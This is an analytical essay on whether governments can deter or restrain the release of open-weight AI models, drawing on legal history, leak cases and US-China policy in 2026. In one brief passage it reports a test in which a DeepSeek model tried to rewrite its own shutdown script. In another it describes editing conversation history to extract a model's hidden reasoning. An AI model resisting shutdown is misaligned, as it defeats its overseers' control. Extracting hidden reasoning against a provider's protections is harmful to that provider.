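A foreign threatener may do better to approach the developer's home government. That government probably knows more about the developer's plans, and it can forbid a release rather than only penalize it. It can also restrain all the developers in its territory at once, which would raise u in the earlier formula.

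China could probably comply with such a demand if it wanted to. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on new open-weight models, and doubts that Beijing will tolerate powerful models with easily removed safeguards for long. If Beijing comes to fear misuse at home, a foreign threat may be almost unnecessary. A public threat could even discourage restraint by making it look like surrender. When Washington threatened Moonshot, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce responded on the day of the planned release, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). Caixin Global reports that the ministry accused the United States of a double standard.

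A government that punished the host state after a release would also harm itself far more than if it punished the company. Tariffs on the whole country over one upload would hurt the government's own importers and invite retaliation. Carrying out a threat to attack data centres could start a war, and the weights would remain public whatever the outcome.

An American government might be unable to comply with a foreign demand to stop a release, even if it wanted to. Courts are very reluctant to let officials stop a publication in advance, a practice known as prior restraint. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions on publishing code must pass strict scrutiny, a demanding constitutional test. An article in Lawfare argues that weights are different, because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights only instruct a machine. The distinction is reasonable,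 but the government could not count on a judge accepting it in a crisis, when there might be only days to make the case.

*United States v. The Progressive* shows that a court order can delay publication but may not prevent it. In March 1979 the US Department of Energy sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government knew about the article before publication because the editors had sent the department a draft. A federal judge granted an injunction, the magazine obeyed, and the article stayed out of print for about six months. Then a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter in which Chuck Hansen, a programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described a similar design. The government dropped the case, *The Progressive* printed the article, and the Justice Department later announced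 that it would not prosecute.

The injunction restrained one publisher, but it failed because another could still publish. The lawsuit also gave information away. Scientists at a government laboratory complained that the official testimony had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct. A government that sued to stop a model's release would similarly reveal that the model could do something dangerous, and competitors might then try to build the same capability.

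Morland worked from public sources, so other people could repeat his work cheaply, whereas training a frontier model takes many chips. An injunction against the only developer with a certain capability might therefore delay its release by months, without another developer releasing an equivalent model in the meantime. But a reader of Morland's article still needed plutonium and a weapons laboratory to build a bomb, while someone who downloads a model that is good at hacking needs only a rented server to use it. An American judge also has much less authority over a developer in Beijing than over *The Progressive*.

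### The investigation of PGP

American officials tried to punish Phil Zimmermann after he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting messages, in 1991. Copies soon reached other countries, and U.S. export rules at the time treated strong encryption as a munition. Federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for about three years before closing the case in early 1996 without charges. By then people around the world were using PGP, and MIT Press had printed its source code as a book, which the export rules did not cover.

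The investigation was an ordeal for Zimmermann, but it recovered no copies and did not keep others from publishing encryption software. The government eased its export rules in 1996 and again, much further, in 2000. Lawsuits added to the pressure for change, including one by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to share an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. EFF, the digital rights group, says such challenges helped establish that code is protected speech. Businesses also wanted encryption for online trade, and foreign companies were already selling it. Because of these other pressures, the easing of the rules does not show on its own that punishment failed to deter.

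PGP is a closer match to open weights than Morland's article because users could run it as soon as they had a copy. But one skilled programmer could write such a program, so there were a great many potential publishers, while far fewer organisations can train a frontier model. Encryption was also mainly protective, so a government facing a model that helped people make biological weapons would have a stronger reason to persist, and perhaps more public support.

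American law still makes it awkward to punish publication as such. The export rules exempt published software, and the Harvard Law Review notes a parallel exemption in sanctions law for existing informational materials. Neither exemption would necessarily protect a developer accused of fraud or theft, so a government that objected to a release might look for some other offence to punish. Future publishers would then learn to avoid that offence, but they might not be deterred from releasing models.

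### Leaks

A leak by an employee or researcher can do as much damage as a deliberate release, and the leaker is much harder to threaten in time because the threatener usually doesn't know who they are until afterwards, if ever. Meta's first LLaMA models leaked this way. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later an anonymous user posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running versions of the models on laptops.

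The LLaMA leak is relevant because the files were actual model weights, but it is a poor guide to whether punishment would deter people from leaking dangerous models. Meta had shared LLaMA widely, the models were far from being weapons, and no government had threatened anyone beforehand. An employee at a frontier laboratory who copied weights that the government considered vital to national security would probably face a determined investigation and a long prison sentence.

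The threat of a criminal sentence for leaking weights is more believable than the threat of sanctions on a foreign developer. A trial has few downsides for the home government, and one conviction could discourage thousands of people with similar access. The main difficulty is finding the leaker. A developer can make this easier by letting fewer people handle the weights and recording each time they do. It might also make tiny, unique changes to every copy it hands out so that a leaked copy could be traced, although a careful leaker might obscure them. Limits on how much data can leave the building would be a form of deterrence by denial, which works by making a leak harder to carry out, since a model of more than a terabyte is hard to send out unnoticed.

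Foreign governments can't prosecute the leaker and may not believe that there was one. To avoid punishment for publishing a model, a developer could stage a leak and blame an unknown insider, which is another of Altman's grey areas. A threatener could respond by holding developers responsible for every leak. That would encourage better security, but it would also punish some honest victims of theft.

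### The threat to publish first

A developer that fears sabotage could threaten to publish its weights if anyone attacks. This is an inference from how releases affect leverage. No developer is known to have made such a threat, and the literature on MAIM contains no detailed account of one.

The threat to publish could be fairly easy to carry out. A developer might store copies of the model in several countries and arrange for a trusted person to post them if its data centre went down. It would normally be reluctant to publish, because doing so gives up its exclusive hold on the model. An attack that destroyed its chips would weaken that reluctance, since the developer could no longer make much use of the model on its own, and publishing would let customers run it elsewhere. A developer in the middle of training could publish only an unfinished model, which may not worry anyone.

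Whether the threat deters an attacker depends on what the attacker fears. Suppose an attack has an even chance of destroying every copy of the model, and the developer publishes the model if any copy survives. The table uses invented losses and ignores the cost of the attack itself.

| Loss to the attacker | State that fears domination | State that fears misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the model private | 40 | 10 |
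| Model becomes public | 10 | 40 |
| Expected loss after an attack | 5 | 20 |

The counter-threat is strongest against governments that mainly fear terrorists and criminals, because they most want to keep dangerous models private. A rival in a race for supremacy is the hardest to deter. If it fears domination, it will still attack, because even the "punishment" leaves it better off than before.

A developer's threat to release its weights if attacked would also make a crisis more dangerous. An attacker that expected the release would want to strike before the model was worth publishing, or to corrupt it without the developer noticing. An automatic system might register a power failure as an attack and release the weights. The developer's own government would have good reason to forbid the threat, since a release would end its lead and expose its citizens to the same misuse as everyone else.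 The threat is therefore more believable from a private company than from a project under close state control.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not discuss this tactic in their advice on releases, but the advice counts against it. They reject any commitment to publish regardless of the risks, and they want developers to test a suspect model thoroughly before releasing it. A developer that promised to publish its model if attacked would be making such a commitment, and would have to keep it without time to test the model.

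The prospect of a restriction can prompt a release even when nobody is attacking the developer. Zimmermann later explained that PGP was released in 1991 because a bill before the US Senate that year seemed to threaten private encryption. A government that announces a future ban on open weights could bring releases forward in the same way, particularly if models published before the deadline stay legal. It can reduce the risk by leaving little time between the announcement and the ban, or by privately asking developers to hold back their weights while it drafts the rule.

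## How the United States, China and developers treat open-weight release

Neither the United States nor China has made a clear threat against open-weight release itself. The United States encourages its own developers to publish models. It also restricts Chinese developers, mostly for reasons unrelated to publication. China encourages publication too, but in October 2026 it proposed export controls that would give it more say over which models leave the country.

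### American support for open models

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan supports open-source and open-weight models. According to the plan, these models could become global standards in parts of business and academic research, which would give them geostrategic value. The plan lets each developer decide whether to release a model openly, and recommends help such as better access to computing for start-ups and academics.

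On this view, countries use open models to compete over whose technology the world uses. A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 takes the same approach by promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Promoting American models might win users from Chinese developers, but it would not keep any capability private, because people in China can download those models too. An American release that overtook Kimi K3.1 Pro would raise the minimum capability available to every state that the United States might later want to threaten.

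American companies also want to keep the open-weight models they already use. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance argued for continued access in early December, saying the models lower AI costs across many industries. A government that threatened to punish releases would have to overcome opposition from its own businesses.

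### Measures against Chinese developers

The United States tightened its chip controls on November 16, 2026, with a Commerce Department rule that aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). These companies had been able to rent the chips in data centres abroad. The rule applies whether or not a company publishes its weights, so it gives companies no reason to keep a model private. It may even encourage publication, as other chip shortages can.

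Governments can also bar their own agencies from using Chinese models. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) counts procurement bans among the main American responses. These bans make most sense for apps that send data to China. An agency that runs downloaded weights on its own machines doesn't have to send data anywhere, though it may still worry about hidden flaws in the model. The bans are also a mild penalty for a developer that gives its weights away, because it was not charging for them.

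The harsher option is the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Exporters need a licence to send American goods, software or technology to any company on it. A government panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026) dates the panel's approval to 2025, so the decision had been pending for months when Reuters revealed it in June 2026. DeepSeek could reasonably conclude that whether it is listed depends more on trade talks than on what it publishes.

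In the summer and autumn of 2026, people in the industry expected Washington to list Chinese developers for distilling American models. Zhou wrote on October 15 that it had listed none for that reason, and no such listing appears to have followed by early December. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List in late November. But the official reason, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), was a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users.

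The Commerce Department added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, to its Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. The listing limits what the company can buy, but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models. Z.ai has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. This doesn't prove that threatening to penalise Z.ai for publishing weights would fail, because the United States never offered to remove it from the list in return for keeping its weights private. But the United States has already used one of its main penalties against Z.ai, a leading publisher of open-weight models, and can't threaten the company with it again.

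### Bans, licences and safe harbours

Several proposals in Congress would let the government stop a release before it happens. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September 2026 that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later bills that would leave stronger state laws in place. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

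| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards and limits on the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A licence before any advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of these bills had become law by early December. A power to block release matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, which the government could later order a company to switch off. The MONITOR Act would come closest to deterrence by denial, because an American developer would need approval first. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does in effect.

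The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, the red line proposed for MAIM. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If open models continue to trail closed ones by the current lag, they would probably pass today's best closed models before the main rules applied.

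American law also has limited reach. A Chinese developer could ignore an American licence requirement and post its weights on a Chinese site. The US government could forbid American companies to host the model, or ban Americans from using it, but people elsewhere would still have it. A ban would take tools from American defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on GLM-5.2 after the July intrusion.

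The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, which would protect a company from liability if it met stated conditions. The paper argues that Chinese laboratories have become the default source for developers who want a model they can run themselves. The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

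A safe harbour could encourage dangerous releases if every open-weight developer qualified, because it would remove a reason for caution. If it covered only developers who had tested their models with the safeguards removed, and whose models stayed below a danger threshold, it would reward careful publishers and leave reckless ones exposed to lawsuits.

### The First Amendment problem

Courts are reluctant to allow prior restraint, but nobody knows how far that reluctance protects model weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. This is prudent, because courts might strike down a system without them the first time the government tried to block a model.

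In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set procedural limits on film censorship. A censor had to decide quickly, and to stop a film, the censor had to go to court and prove that the First Amendment did not protect it. The court then had to rule promptly. A similar system for AI might give a regulator several weeks to test a model before it had to approve the release or persuade a judge to forbid it. That would suit a developer that wanted a predictable schedule, but the government might struggle to prove its case without revealing how to misuse the model.

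Lower courts have disagreed about restrictions on publishing software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with Daniel Bernstein, ruling that the licensing rules for encryption code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide it. In 2001 another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges agreed that computer code was speech, but they allowed the order because it targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

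The DeCSS ruling is the more encouraging one for regulators because people download weights mostly for what a model can do. But DeCSS remained easy to find after the film studios won, because other people had already copied the program, and some printed its code on T-shirts.

If the United States banned Chinese models, the government could defend a ban on DeepSeek's own app with an argument similar to the one it made about TikTok. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American market, relying on the government's concern about the data that the app collected. That argument would be harder to make against DeepSeek's weights running on an American company's servers, where DeepSeek collects no data.

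### China's support for openness and control

Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. He also called for stronger awareness of risk, for AI to stay secure and controllable, and for better measures against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against taking the speech as unconditional support for open weights. Chinese leaders have long paired development with security, and a Chinese regulation on generative AI requires the state to give both equal emphasis. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

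China closely regulates AI services at home, especially to censor and monitor political content. Its rules for generative AI cover services offered to the public inside China, so they don't apply to a foreign company that downloads Kimi K3 and runs it in Frankfurt. Chinese developers build some political discipline into the weights, according to Webster, but a foreign user can train much of it away.

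Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, by law or otherwise. He infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. His inference seems likely to be right for such prominent models, though officials may have had less than two weeks to examine Kimi K3 in its final form.

Webster disagrees with the many observers who expect Beijing to restrict open models once dissidents can use them. He argues that identity checks and surveillance would make it hard to use a model to organise large numbers of people inside China, and that the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger for restrictions. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) in July that China might decide leading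 models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

In October, China proposed export restrictions on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. According to an account affiliated with state television, cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs without the developer needing permission. The restrictions would apply when a company transferred the underlying technology abroad or deployed it on foreign servers. In June, by contrast, the United States had treated foreigners' access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export. The Chinese distinction takes better account of the fact that publishing a model can't be undone.

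The same account announced on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for publishing models and licensing them abroad. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro two weeks later, so the proposal has not ended Chinese open releases. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing can stop these releases when it chooses.

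That signal may restrain developers even if Beijing refuses nobody. A company that has to register each release must tell officials what it plans to publish, and it may drop a model they dislike if it depends on their goodwill. Registration would also give Beijing reliable notice before the weights appear, which foreign governments lack. But officials might use the process mainly to protect Chinese technology from competitors, in which case they could hold back a valuable but harmless model and approve a dangerous one with little commercial value.

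### What Trump and Xi discussed

None of the reported outcomes of the Trump–Xi meetings in September and November 2026 dealt with open weights. At the September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs from the summit, though analysts valued the working groups it created.

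The incident channel could help a government that has only days to object to a release. But the White House did not define "incident" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), so a developer's plan to publish a dangerous model might not qualify until somebody had misused the model.

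Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to discussing the publication of model weights. If Chinese and American testers measured hacking ability the same way, they could agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold, but they would still have to agree on how to respond.

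The main AI agreement Bessent announced afterwards was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi also called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*).

Washington has been wary of going further. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president also resisted a few days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November Bessent called some Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers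 were using them, but that his remedy was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A lead would give American defenders better tools but would not stop Chinese developers from releasing another model.

### Why developers publish and what they hold back

Chinese developers benefit in several ways from releasing open weights. Webster notes that Alibaba's open Qwen models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, and that their users may also buy more from Chinese cloud companies. A well-received release helps a start-up attract investors and recruits, and releasing weights also helps companies that are short of chips. Beijing may also welcome cheap Chinese models that challenge the high prices of American competitors.

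A threat would have to outweigh everything a developer gains from publishing a model's weights, but an offer might need to replace only some of those gains. A developer that publishes because it lacks chips might keep a model private if it had enough chips to serve more customers itself. One that publishes to attract recruits could release a weaker model and keep its best one private. Neither arrangement would do much to persuade a company whose whole reputation depends on openness.

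Meta's position on open release has changed. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended open models partly on business grounds. Meta did not make money by selling access to AI models, so publishing Llama cost it little revenue, and it did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. How much of this change came from concern about safety is unclear, because a company with a better model may also have a stronger commercial reason to keep it closed.

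DeepSeek announced a more detailed policy on December 3, 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company remains committed to open weights but will require separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. DeepSeek may therefore offer some models online without releasing their weights.

A recent test illustrates why the two decisions should be separate. About a week before the announcement, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them. The higher figure is the relevant one for an open-weight release because users can leave the filters out. It's unclear whether the test influenced the policy.

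DeepSeek will compare each candidate for release with leading closed models and with the strongest downloadable model, which sets the capability floor. The comparison with the floor is sensible, but the floor can still rise in small steps. If a rule let every developer release models up to 5 points more dangerous than the strongest public one, six releases could raise the floor by 30 points without anyone breaking it.

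Comparing an open-weight model with closed models requires more care, because developers of closed models can still block attackers. If DeepSeek treated everything a closed model can do as already available to everyone, it would underestimate how much its own release added.

### Measures against distillation

Closed developers try to stop others from copying their models' abilities. Their terms of service generally forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs, but a company that uses false accounts can ignore the terms. Technical measures are harder to evade. OpenAI, for instance, has hidden the full reasoning text of its reasoning models since releasing the first one in 2024, partly to keep competitors from training on it.

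Anthropic added new defences in October 2026, after reporting industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models. According to Zhou, a defence called "preserved thinking" restricts users from changing the history of a conversation. Software that uses a model through an API normally resends the earlier messages with each request, so a customer can edit what the model appears to have said and may get it to reveal reasoning that is otherwise hidden. Anthropic also strengthened the isolation between its models.

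These measures work by denial. They may leave a publisher with a weaker model to release, but they don't threaten it with any penalty. If they lengthened a four-month lag to six months, governments would have 50% more time between a closed model's release and that of its open equivalent. How much time they add is unknown, because distillation is only one way of catching up. The defences also have drawbacks for honest customers, some of whom have good reasons to edit a conversation, such as removing an error before asking the model to continue.

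### Countries that depend on public models

Thorbecke reports anxiety that Beijing might cut off access to Chinese models that start-ups and research institutions around the world now depend on. The models appeal to these users because they are a cheap alternative to American ones and can be adapted to their needs. She thinks a cut-off could hurt these users even more than it would hurt the Chinese AI industry.

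If China banned new exports, these users would keep the copies they had already downloaded, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost all access to two models in June. But the downloaded copies would become outdated, and a country that received no new models would soon notice. It could turn to American or European open models, although in early December the best American one was well behind the best Chinese one.

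Public weights help protect these countries against decisions made in Washington and Beijing. They would have good reason to oppose an agreement that let the two powers keep their best models and deny them to everyone else. Washington and Beijing could promise them access through an API instead, but the June shutdown showed how quickly such access can end. A more acceptable agreement might leave ordinary models open and restrict only those with a few specified dangerous abilities.

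### Who could restrain the leading publishers

The Chinese government is in the best position to restrain the leading publishers of open-weight models, since most of them are Chinese. Others have weaker means of restraining these publishers, and all of them would give something up by doing so.

| Who | How | What they would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Refuse permission to export the weights | Foreign users, cloud business and pressure on American prices |
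| Washington | Impose sanctions, or offer chips in return for restraint | Calmer trade relations, or some of its lead in computing |
| Publishers | Keep their most dangerous models private | Attention, recruits and the computing that other hosts provide |
| Download sites and cloud companies | Refuse to carry a model | Customers, who can use another host |

The best American models are already closed, so an agreement not to publish the most capable models would restrict Chinese developers far more than American ones. The United States would probably have to offer China something in return. Chips are the obvious choice, but Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy with a licence. Newer chips would be more tempting, but would also help China catch up. The United States could instead promise to keep DeepSeek off the Entity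 List, or to remove Z.ai from it, if each company kept certain models private.

A foreign offer or threat would affect China's decision to allow a release only for some models. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing an ordinary model brings China benefits worth 10 and causes it harm worth 2. Beijing would want to allow that release, and only a penalty or reward worth more than 8 would change its mind. If another model brought benefits of 12 but could help criminals attack Chinese power stations, with expected harm of 20, Beijing should block it without any foreign pressure. For a model with benefits of 12 and harm of 9, a penalty or reward worth slightly more than 3 could change the decision.

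Washington and Beijing therefore share an interest in keeping private the narrow class of models that would help small groups do great damage in either country. They don't share an interest in ending open release altogether, because Beijing benefits when Chinese models spread and Washington wants American ones to replace them. This narrow class should grow as public models get better at hacking, but the two governments may not recognise that at the same time. American officials already complain about attacks that use Chinese models, while Chinese officials have so far let the releases continue.

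The United States and China might not need a treaty to restrict the open-weight release of dangerous models. Each could tell the other what it would not allow. Beijing could then refuse to register a dangerous model, and Washington could block one under a law like the bills now before Congress. Each could check the other's compliance by watching what developers publish, without inspecting data centres. This arrangement might satisfy officials such as Kratsios, who object to international control of AI.

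However, each government could still let its military or intelligence services use a model that it kept from the public, and each would know that the other could do the same. Restricting publication would make criminals less dangerous, but it would leave each government with larger secret advantages to fear from the other. It would also restore some of their leverage over each other's projects.
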